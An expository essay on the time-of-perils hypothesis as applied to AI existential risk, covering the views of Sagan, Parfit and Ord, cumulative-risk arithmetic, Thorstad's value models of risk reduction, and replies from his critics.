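# The time-of-perils hypothesis applied to AI, and its critics

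## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The time-of-perils hypothesis is the claim that humanity faces a high risk of existential catastrophe now, but that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives until then. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future, for example through a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period. The hypothesis matters most to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority and often recommend reducing existential risk as a way to do it. Writers on the subject have treated artificial intelligence both as the gravest of the present dangers and as a means of ending them.

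### Sagan, Parfit and Rees

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who described in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) a course of events that might repeat itself on many planets. Life appears, and an intelligent species evolves. The species invents technology and finds that its knowledge can save or take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilizations set limits on their own conduct and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish.

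Sagan placed humanity's time of perils in the few centuries around the present. His list of dangers included greenhouse warming, ozone damage, nuclear weapons, biological weapons and even the technology for deflecting asteroids, but not AI. His solution was to settle other worlds, since a disaster on one planet would probably leave people on the others unharmed.

Sagan also contrasted this picture with an argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated humanity's future from its age alone. Gott reasoned that if there is nothing special about the moment at which we ask, we are probably not living very near the beginning or the end of our species' history. He concluded with 97.5% confidence that humans will last no more than 8 million years, and with the same confidence that they will last at least another 12 years. Sagan answered that the moment is special because, for the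 first time, a species can destroy itself and can also leave its planet. The ability to destroy itself makes the near future more dangerous than Gott calculated, while the ability to leave makes the distant future safer for those who reach it. This is the time-of-perils hypothesis in outline, though Sagan put no probabilities on it and admitted that he could not predict whether the destructive technologies would outweigh the protective ones.

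The philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view for decades. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) traces it through two of his books. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely. MacAskill points out that Parfit asserts this in his books without arguing for it. The only argument MacAskill found is in a 2015 talk, and it is close to Sagan's. Parfit said there that several things could end human history soon, and that humanity would be less exposed to them if it were spread over many planets.

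In a 2003 book, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the chance that civilization would collapse by 2100 at 50%. Philosophers still cite this estimate as evidence of how dangerous the century is. But survivors might rebuild after a collapse, so the estimate implies a lower chance of existential catastrophe, perhaps much lower.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the fullest statement of the view in *The Precipice* (2020). He uses Sagan's passage as the epigraph to the first chapter and dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb. In Ord's account, humanity faced a greater threat from itself than from nature from then on.

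The comparison depends on an estimate of natural risk, from sources such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, which can be based on humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) quotes Ord's reasoning that natural risk could not be as high as 1% a century, because a species would be very unlikely to survive 2,000 such centuries in a row (the chance is about two in a billion). Ord settles on 1 in 10,000 a century, which would give a species a better than 80% chance of lasting as long as humanity has. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses have no such record, let alone AI, so the estimates for these risks are judgments.

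Ord estimates that existential risk was about 1 in 100 over the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 over the next hundred years. The largest source he names is unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not reliably pursue the aims its developers or humanity intend. He puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10, compared with 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He asks readers to treat the figures only as the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an otherwise admiring commentary, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. It also points out that Ord concentrates on a system that seizes control of the future, and does not make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes two other risks he mentions, a gradual handover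 of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of AI.

Ord has since revisited these numbers without replacing them. In a talk on February 4, 2024, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, while the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in many ways with no clear overall direction. He thought competition between companies had made the AI risk worse, government attention had made it better, and the move from game-playing systems to language models had done some of both. He said none of the figures had "moved that far". In an interview recorded on July 2, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans in all areas, could easily be more than a decade away. He also thought it unlikely, though credible, that AI systems improving themselves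 would set off an explosion in capability. These views concern timing and speed, so they need not change an estimate that covers a hundred years.

Ord writes in the book that the period of danger is "unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries". It could end because humanity lowers the risk to a sustainable level or because humanity destroys itself, so predicting a short period does not imply predicting survival. Ord thinks humanity will probably get through, because people can address risks that people have created. But he does not expect the risk to fall on its own. If humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom, he expects the risk to rise each century.

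### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Why can't a high level of risk simply continue? The answer is arithmetic, and it requires two quantities that are easy to confuse. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, if none has happened before it. Cumulative risk is the chance of catastrophe at any time within a long stretch made up of many periods. With a constant hazard rate *r* per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the cumulative risk is whatever remains:

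cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

At a risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%. At 0.01% a century, Ord's figure for natural risk, the chance of surviving a million years (10,000 centuries) is about 37%.

| Hazard rate per century | Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | about 2 in 10 billion | effectively none |
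| 1 in 6 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million | effectively none |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | effectively none |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

The last row relates to what Ord calls existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". The example is Ord's, and *What is existential security*, a commentary that quotes the relevant pages of his book, compares it with a steady 1% risk. Holding risk at 1% a century would be a great improvement on 1 in 6, but humanity would still last only another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If the risk instead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is just over 90%, because the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to stay small.

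Ord concludes that humanity has to keep reducing risk every century. The commentary adds that a constant rate would also be enough if it were low relative to the time available. For example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year, held for a trillion years, gives a cumulative risk of about 1%. The rate required therefore depends on how long a future one hopes for. A rate low enough for a government planning a hundred years ahead may add up to a very high risk over a million years.

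Suppose that in a time of perils the hazard rate is 20% per century for three centuries and 0.01% per century from then on. The chance of surviving the first three centuries is 51%, and the chance of reaching a million years is about 19%. If the rate stayed at 20%, the chance of reaching a million years would be practically zero.

### Risks that accrue and risks that pass

Whether a hazard rate can fall depends partly on the kind of risk behind it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk keeps accruing for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, just as each further year living on a flood plain adds to the chance of being flooded. A step risk comes from passing through a single transition. A patient who survives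 a surgical operation, for example, does not face its dangers again the next year.

A state risk is a reason to leave the dangerous condition as soon as possible, but with a step risk, the choice between hurrying and waiting depends on whether delay would make the transition safer.

The entry associates state risks with nature (asteroids are its example) and step risks with human technology. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a technology can pose a step risk when it arrives and a state risk afterward. Nuclear weapons, for example, were invented long ago, and large arsenals on alert still add to the danger every year. The entry also describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk, and much of the argument over whether AI danger is brief depends on whether that is correct.

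### Three claims in one

*High risk, low reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, puts the hypothesis into a form that allows calculation. Thorstad argues that the astronomical importance many longtermists attach to reducing existential risk depends on the hypothesis if present risk is high, and that the hypothesis is poorly supported. His version has three quantities: the risk *r* in each century of the perilous period, the length *N* of that period in centuries, and the much lower post-peril risk *r*ₗ in each century afterwards. To accept the hypothesis is to accept a claim about each of them:

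- Risk is high now.
- The period of high risk is short.
- Risk afterwards is very low and stays very low.

Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. Present risk might be far below Ord's estimate, in which case this is not an especially perilous time. Safety might be a long way off. If reaching it takes ten centuries at 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving that long. Or risk might drop soon, but only to 1% per century, or drop to almost nothing and rise again with a new invention. Thorstad's blog summary of the paper describes the later risk as "permanently low", and permanence is by far the hardest part to establish because it is a claim about every later century.

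The three claims also need different evidence. A catalogue of dangerous technologies supports the view that risk is high now, but gives no reason to expect it to fall. It is, if anything, evidence against a fall, since a civilization that has produced several such technologies in a hundred years may well produce more. Ord's point that high risk is unsustainable does not show that risk will fall either. It shows that humanity cannot have both a high constant hazard rate and a very long future, but not whether the rate will fall or humanity's future will be cut short.

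MacAskill, who calls the hypothesis the Time of Perils view, adds that someone deciding what to do needs to know whether people alive now can do an unusual amount to reduce the risk. If nobody could reduce it, knowing that the century is dangerous would not help them decide.

### Why AI enters twice

By Ord's estimates, unaligned AI accounts for roughly three fifths of the existential risk over the next hundred years. Anyone who doubts his AI estimate must therefore doubt most of the total and much of the case that risk is high now.

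AI is also among the reasons for expecting risk to fall. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces a 2022 comment by the researcher Carl Shulman listing seven developments that would together bring the rate of catastrophe close to zero within a few centuries. Five of them, such as cheap detection of dangerous pathogens, do not require AI. One of the other two is that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, along with "many other things". The other is that advanced technology would make stable policies possible, for example by having AI police systems enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

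These two roles are separate, and doing well in the first does not guarantee doing well in the second. If all of the AI risk is removed from Ord's 1 in 6 estimate, a risk of about 7% a century remains from engineered diseases and other sources. At that rate, humanity would have roughly even odds of surviving ten centuries. Harmless AI would therefore not be enough to end the time of perils. AI would also have to reduce the other risks, and keep doing so without becoming dangerous itself.

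## Value models: why the importance of reducing risk depends on later risk

Suppose a government could cut this century's existential risk by a tenth. How much good this would do depends on how long humanity would last afterward, and therefore on the risk in later centuries. Thorstad models this dependence in *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023).

Thorstad's target is a pair of views that many longtermists hold together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high (20% in his examples). The astronomical value thesis is the view that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical expected value. In most of Thorstad's models, pessimism counts against the thesis, though it seems to support it because people usually do more about probable threats than improbable ones. He grants his opponents their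 ethics, including that future people count as much as present people and that more good lives are better than fewer, so the dispute is about quantities.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised and Thomas Adamczewski set out at greater length. An earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits it to both. The model rests on three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so that nothing of value comes after it. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

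*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, its value in the model is *fv*, whatever *r* is. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and even eliminating it is worth only one century's value.

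The level of risk makes no difference because *r* cancels out. The action raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected value of later ones. The product is *fv*. At 20% risk, a one-tenth cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries. At 2% risk, the same cut adds only a fifth of a point, but survival is worth 50 centuries. In both cases, the cut is worth a tenth of a century. In *Summary*, a plain-language account of the paper, Harris likewise explains that when risk is high there is more of it to remove, but the future is likely to be short.

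A tenth of a century of human life is still a great deal, so reducing risk still matters under this model. But the model rules out the argument that any reduction, however tiny, must outweigh everything else. With ten billion people alive, a century contains a trillion years of life, and cutting the risk by one trillionth of its level would be worth one year of life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

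Comparing a cut from 20% to 10% with a cut from 2% to 1% may be unfair, since the larger cut may be much harder to achieve. Thorstad therefore also considers absolute reductions, which remove a fixed number of percentage points. If *f* now stands for the amount removed, the value is *fv*/*r*. Taking one point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2% risk is worth half a century. On this comparison, the higher the risk, the less a reduction is worth. Which comparison is better depends on how much a given effort reduces risk in practice, which the model does not specify. A very dangerous world may offer easy precautions that a safer world has already taken.

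### Growth and lasting reductions

One relation holds in all of these models. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* multiplies the chance of surviving the century, and therefore the value of the whole expected future, by the same factor. The gain is

*V* × *fr*/(1 − *r*)

where *V* is the value of the future without the action. For a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk, this is one fortieth of *V*. An action of this kind can have astronomical value only if the expected future already does.

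The future might be worth more because later centuries are better or more populous than this one. Thorstad tries linear growth, in which the *n*th century from now is worth *n* times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth *n*² times as much. The action is then worth *fv*/*r* with linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic. He also considers cubic growth, which might occur if humanity settled space in all directions at a constant speed. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in units of *v*.

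| Growth in value | Risk 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth raises the value in every column, but by far the most where risk is low, because high risk makes humanity unlikely to reach the valuable later centuries. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 20% should value the action about 10,000 times less than someone who puts it at 0.2%.

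If value grows still faster, reducing risk can be very valuable even when the risk is 20%. In reply to a critic, Thorstad calculated that the same action would be worth about 1,085 centuries if value grew with the fourth power of time and about 24,000 if it grew with the fifth. If value grows exponentially, and faster than the chance of survival falls, the total expected value is infinite. Thorstad considers exponential growth implausible over such periods. At 2.1% a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

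An action today might also lower the risk in later centuries. Eliminating the risk for the next *N* centuries is worth *N* centuries. Cutting it by a fraction *f* in every century forever is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, a permanent one-tenth cut is worth five ninths of a century, and a permanent nine-tenths cut 45 centuries. These gains are modest for a change to the whole future, because even a nine-tenths cut leaves a risk of 2% per century.

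Harris points out that the value of a permanent reduction in risk depends far more on the final level of risk than on the starting level. Permanently lowering risk to 0.01% per century is worth about 9,995 centuries if the risk is now 20%, and about 9,900 if it is now 1%. Eliminating risk forever would have infinite value in the model, but Thorstad knows of no proposed action that could achieve this.

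### The time of perils in the model

The remaining way to combine pessimism about this century with a very valuable future is to suppose that the risk will fall. In Thorstad's time-of-perils model, the risk is *r* in each of *N* perilous centuries and *r*ₗ in every century after that. A future at the post-peril level of risk is worth

V_SAFE = *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

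*f*·*v*·[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f*·*r*·(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1)·V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the extra value humanity can expect during the perilous period. It can never exceed *v*, so any astronomical value has to come from the part after the plus sign. That part multiplies *fr*, the amount the action adds to the chance of surviving this century, by (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), the chance of then surviving the remaining perilous centuries, and by V_SAFE, the value humanity gets if it survives them all.

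Thorstad's table of results follows, for a one-tenth cut in a 20% risk, again in units of *v*.

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of the paper's penultimate draft gives a value of 160 centuries for a two-century perilous period and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, as does the text of Thorstad's 2022 working paper. The formula and the tables in both give 16 centuries for 0.1%, and 160 for 0.01%.)

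Thorstad concludes that the perilous period must be short and the later risk very low for reducing risk now to be very valuable. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first has good reason to put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever they do, and might do better to enjoy their remaining time.

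The two conditions can partly make up for each other, though. Ten more centuries at 20% risk per century reduce the chance of surviving the perilous period by a factor of about nine, which a tenfold reduction in post-peril risk roughly offsets. With a post-peril risk of one in a million, the action would be worth about 290 centuries even if the perilous period lasted 20 centuries. Thorstad's table stops at a post-peril risk of 0.01%, so it makes a long perilous period look more decisive than it would be if the later risk were far lower.

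The model also restores, within limits, the ordinary intuition that greater danger makes reducing it more valuable. If the perilous period lasts one century, doubling the estimate of this century's risk doubles the value of cutting it by a tenth, because the cut removes twice as much risk and the future after that century is unchanged. In general, higher estimates increase the main term of the formula as long as *r* is below 1/*N*. At 20% risk, this holds if the perilous period lasts fewer than five centuries. Someone who believes that the danger is great but brief is therefore right to count its size as a further reason to act.

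### Applying the formula to AI

The simplest story about AI has a perilous period of one century. Suppose that advanced AI arrives in this century, that the transition carries a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that humanity then enters the post-peril period if it survives. With *N* = 1 the formula reduces to *frv*/*r*ₗ. A program of safety research that cut the risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would have the following values:

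| Risk per century after the AI transition | Value of the program |
|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 2*v* |
| 0.01% | 200*v* |
| One in a million | 20,000*v* |

Two advisers could agree about everything that will happen this century, including how dangerous AI is and how much the program would help, and still value the program differently by a factor of 10,000. This would happen if one expected advanced AI to hold all later risks to one in a million per century, while the other expected new systems and new weapons to keep the risk at 1%. Evidence that present AI systems are dangerous, or that safety research works, would not reduce the difference, because the advisers already agree about both.

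A risk of one in a million per century is a demanding standard, a hundred times lower than Ord's estimate of the risk from nature alone. To achieve it, humanity would need much better protection from asteroids and supervolcanoes than the luck it has relied on so far, as well as protection from everything it might invent. At 1%, the program is still worth two centuries of human life, which would justify a very large budget but would not make every other cause negligible.

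### Cumulative risk and background risk

Many published estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far higher than Thorstad's. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) traces part of the difference to how those estimates treat risk over time.

One of Thorstad's examples comes from Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom reasoned that reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred million lives (10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸). Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects that the risk being reduced is cumulative over all ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the hazard rate can be no more than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad prints 1.6). If the rate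 is now 20%, achieving this seemingly tiny reduction requires making every century about a hundred thousand times safer.

People alive today mostly influence the risk in their own century and perhaps in a few that follow. If the risk were 20% in every century, taking one millionth of a percentage point off this century's risk would save about 50 lives in expectation, and Bostrom's figure of a hundred million would be two million times too high. His figure would be right if the risk fell to practically nothing after this century, as it would under a very strong form of the time-of-perils hypothesis, because surviving this century would then secure nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives.

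Thorstad also argues that generations would find it hard to cooperate on keeping risk low. If the aim is an average risk of one in a million per century, and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to make up for it. Each of them would have its own reasons to do less to reduce risk, and no earlier generation could punish it for doing so.

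The other error Thorstad identifies is ignoring background risk, the existential risk that remains from other sources when one is removed. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years unless a biological catastrophe cut that short. In one version of their model, saving a year of life cost between $18 and $50. When Thorstad added other risks, bringing the total to 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. When he also assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century, it rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

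If total risk is 1% per century instead of 20%, and the reduction lasts forever, the cost in that version stays at $18 to $50. So biosecurity looks cost-effective in a fairly safe world but not in a very dangerous one, even though the money removes the same amount of biological risk in both. Thorstad describes a "dialectical flip," in which people who argue that existential risk is low, in order to show that reducing it is unimportant, may be helping their opponents. The flip disappears if the perilous period is short.

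The same reasoning applies to AI. Without AI, Ord's estimates leave a background risk of about 7.4%, if the risks are independent. Suppose, contrary to Ord's expectations, that his total risk of 1 in 6 recurs every century. The expected future is then worth five centuries. Removing the AI risk forever raises this to only 12.5 centuries, because the other risks remain, and removing it for this century alone adds little more than half a century.

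By contrast, if this century's risk stayed at 1 in 6 but AI then protected the survivors from every danger so well that the total risk was 0.01% per century, the expected future would be worth about 8,300 centuries. The case for treating AI safety as overwhelmingly important therefore depends on both the danger this century and AI's protection afterwards.

### Must the later risk be constant?

Critics of the models have objected most to the assumption that post-peril risk stays at a fixed level. A constant risk above zero makes eventual extinction almost certain, however low the risk is. At 0.01% per century, for example, humanity would last a million years on average, and its chance of lasting ten million would be about 1 in 22,000. Some critics find this absurd for a rich and capable civilization that is trying to survive. Engineers routinely make machines thousands of times more reliable,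 and a population spread over many places could survive a disaster in any one of them. Survival is also some evidence that the risk was lower than people thought.

Thorstad replies that most models give humanity a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk keeps falling at an exponential rate or faster, and falls quickly enough. He says the risk may fall this way, but anyone who relies on that claim should explain what would cause the fall.

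Humanity has a chance of surviving forever if the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total, which does not require an exponential fall in risk. If the risk in the *n*th century were 1% divided by *n*², the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be about 98%. If it were 1% divided by *n*, humanity would eventually die out even though the risk kept shrinking toward zero. Thorstad is therefore right that a decline in risk isn't enough unless it is fast enough and continues for as long as humanity exists.

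V_SAFE depends heavily on the risk in centuries about which nobody has any evidence, as the objection and the reply show. If the post-peril risk stays at 0.01% per century, V_SAFE is about 10,000 centuries. If the risk falls quickly enough, V_SAFE is limited only by when the universe becomes uninhabitable. A critic who prefers the falling risk has made the time-of-perils hypothesis a stronger claim, which needs a stronger argument.

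Later risk might also be low in most centuries and high in a few. Thorstad raises this possibility because people will probably invent more destructive technologies after today's. If the AI transition were followed by a hundred safe centuries, then one with a 20% risk, and this pattern kept repeating, survivors of the transition could expect about 500 centuries. The safety program in the AI example would then be worth about 10*v*, which is much more than if the danger never let up but far less than 20,000*v*. People living in one of the safe periods could easily mistake it for the permanent end of the danger.

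A single later period of high risk does much less harm than risk that keeps returning. If humanity faces one more century with a 20% risk, the expected value of everything after that century falls by a fifth. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a few later crises, provided they do not keep coming.

The assumption that every catastrophe causes extinction also matters for AI. A system that took control might leave people alive in a diminished world, or might build a civilization of its own that had some value. Thorstad leaves out such cases, partly because many of the estimates he examines also do, and partly because on many views little value would remain after such a catastrophe. Preventing a takeover would be worth half as much as the models imply if a world under misaligned AI kept half the value of a good future, and more than they imply if that world were worse than no world at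 all. Neither possibility changes how the result depends on later risk, because a good future still has to last to be worth a great deal.

### Years instead of centuries, and a sudden rise in value

The century is an arbitrary unit, and too coarse for AI, where the dangerous period might last ten or twenty years. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses years instead and allows risk and value to change over time in any way. The report also allows an action's persistence, the number of years for which it lowers the risk, to vary, whereas earlier models mostly fixed it at one century. In one of Muñoz Morán's examples, a law restricting the computing power available for AI might last only five years before the next government repeals it.

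Thorstad's limit still holds when the unit changes. With constant risk and constant value, eliminating the risk for any number of years, whether five or a hundred, is worth exactly that many years of value. But the change does show that "reducing this century's risk" overstates what most policies do. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions will affect the risk for more than 50 years.

In the report's worked example, the annual risk is 0.2229% for a hundred years, which adds up to 20% over the century, and 0.01% after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like the present one. If the higher risk continued indefinitely, the same action would be worth about 2.5 such years. The gap is fairly small because an annual risk of 0.01% is about 1% per century, which is high by the standards of the time-of-perils hypothesis.

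Muñoz Morán then calculates results for 20 combinations of risk and value. Some appear below, for an action that lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023.

| Path of the risk | Constant value | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
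| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of about a hundred million. The time-of-perils hypothesis multiplies the value of the action by about 18 if every year has the same value, and by about 160,000 if the value of each year grows cubically. With the settings used here, the action is worth little more under exponentially declining risk than under constant risk. The hypothesis greatly increases the value of the action only if risk falls early and by a large amount.

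The last column, logistic growth, is the most awkward for Thorstad's argument. In this model, value rises steeply and then levels off. Several critics think this is more realistic than a steady climb, because an expanding civilization might capture most of the available energy and matter fairly soon and then be unable to grow further. One critic suggested that a century in the distant future could be worth more than a billion times as much as the present one. Thorstad replied that he had not modeled logistic growth and invited the critic to do so.

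Suppose the risk stays at 20% in every century, but every century after this one is worth a billion times as much as this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth about 80 million centuries like the present. Reducing risk can therefore have astronomical value even if risk stays high and there is no time of perils, because humanity needs to survive only a few centuries to gain an enormous amount of value. If the jump in value came after a hundred centuries, it would add almost nothing, because humanity would be very unlikely to survive that long.

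Thorstad's conclusion therefore holds only if value does not rise enormously within the next few centuries, a condition his own growth models leave implicit. This matters for AI because people who expect it to bring great danger soon often expect it to bring very rapid growth soon as well. Even in Muñoz Morán's logistic column, though, a fall in risk after the perilous period makes the action 48 times as valuable. Later risk therefore still matters, but enormous growth in value can also make the action very valuable.

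Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future is finite in these scenarios as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. The proof does not cover a risk that falls all the way to zero, or exponential growth without a ceiling. Muñoz Morán warns against relying on particular figures because there is so little data to fit the model to. Comparisons across columns and rows are more informative than the numbers themselves.

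### How many people there will be

In all of these models, *v* is the value of a period, which for most longtermists depends largely on how many people are alive. Thorstad argues that estimates of the future population often wrongly use the number of people a region could support in place of the number likely to live there. William MacAskill, for instance, pictures ten billion people in each century for 500 million years, or 50 quadrillion lives. But fertility is falling almost everywhere. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

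On that projection, V_SAFE would be small even if the post-peril risk were zero, because the safe centuries would be nearly empty. But the projection assumes that present behavior will continue for thousands of years, during which customs and technology could change many times. A promise of permanent safety has the same weakness. Thorstad thinks neither high-fertility groups nor new reproductive technology is likely to reverse the decline, but he invites readers to remain uncertain. He also notes that digital minds, if people create them and program them to value expansion, might fill the available space much more readily than humans would.

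The value of preventing extinction depends on later risk even if humanity spreads through the galaxy. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared a million dollars spent on preventing extinction with a million spent on global health, assuming that humanity would eventually settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction did more good if later risk was below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad changed one assumption, giving settlers a thousand years to fill each new world before their descendants moved on to the next, about five light-years away. The threshold fell to about 0.145% per century. Ord's estimate of the risk over the next hundred years is more than a hundred times higher than that.

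Alexandrie and Eden raise a different problem in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023; published as a book chapter in 2025). They accept that future generations count equally and that most people who will ever live may not have been born yet, but they ask whether extinction is the only kind of disaster that affects all of those generations. The usual argument assumes that humanity recovers from any lesser disaster, so a war that killed half the population would make no difference to the number of people alive a thousand years later.

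Standard economic models of fertility often imply that a catastrophe can reduce the population permanently. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the world's people and destroys half its factories, houses and machines. Each survivor has as much capital to work with as before, so wages are unchanged, and people have as many children each as they would have had without the war. Every later generation is therefore half the size it would have been. Preventing such a war, like preventing extinction, saves the same proportion of people in the distant future as in the present.

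The main exception is the Malthusian model, in which natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a disaster have more resources each and raise larger families until the population returns to its limit. But in that model, permanently increasing the supply of resources would permanently increase the population, and so would also benefit every later generation. Alexandrie and Eden conclude that other interventions can be at least as cost-effective as preventing extinction. Their result depends on economic models that nobody has tested over thousands of years, and it does not show that reducing existential risk has little value. If they are right, a long and safe future would increase the value of preventing a war that kills half of humanity, as well as the value of preventing extinction.

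## Arguments for a fall in risk that do not rely on AI

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* examines three causes that other writers have proposed for a fall in existential risk: humanity may become wiser, become richer, or spread to other planets. The cause would have to be powerful, since someone who puts present risk at 20% per century and hopes for a post-peril risk of 0.01% expects risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 within a few centuries.

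### Wisdom

Sagan argued that humanity was in danger because technology had increased its power faster than its wisdom had grown. He warned that if humanity kept gaining power without wisdom, it would surely destroy itself. Ord quotes him with approval. On this view, the risk will fall once humanity is wise enough to handle its power.

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* one way risk might fall without AI. An optimist, he wrote, could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century as prejudices recede, insights accumulate and people get used to thinking about global risks and abstract probabilities. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable but thinks the trends are too moderate to reduce risk as much as the time-of-perils hypothesis requires. He also points out that Bostrom attributes the idea to an optimist, who does not claim that greater sanity alone would end the danger.

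Ord's version concerns humanity as a whole, which he compares to a young person who has yet to acquire adult virtues such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. A group can have qualities its members lack, so humanity could become more patient through better institutions even if the average person did not.

Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain why these virtues should grow or how much they would reduce risk, and he tries to estimate the effect of one of them, unity. A government that cares only about its own citizens counts only their share of the harm from a global catastrophe, while a united humanity would count everyone's. For a country with 5% of the world's people, unification would make reducing existential risk at most 20 times as important. Only India and China are at least this large, although Thorstad says many countries are. The factor would be less than six for each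 of them, but about 24 for the United States and over 100 for Britain, so for most governments the limit is higher than he suggests.

However, a stronger incentive need not reduce risk in proportion. Suppose doubling the money spent on safety halves the risk. If the stakes were 20 times as high, a government that weighed the cost against the harm would spend about 4.5 times as much, cutting a 20% risk to about 4.5%. That risk would be much lower, but still far above 0.01%.

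Thorstad's estimate leaves out another effect of unity. Some of the danger exists only because countries are rivals. A world state would have no foreign enemy to deter with nuclear weapons and no arms race to win, so unification could reduce risk even if nobody cared more about risk than before. It would do less to stop a small group that wanted to release an engineered disease.

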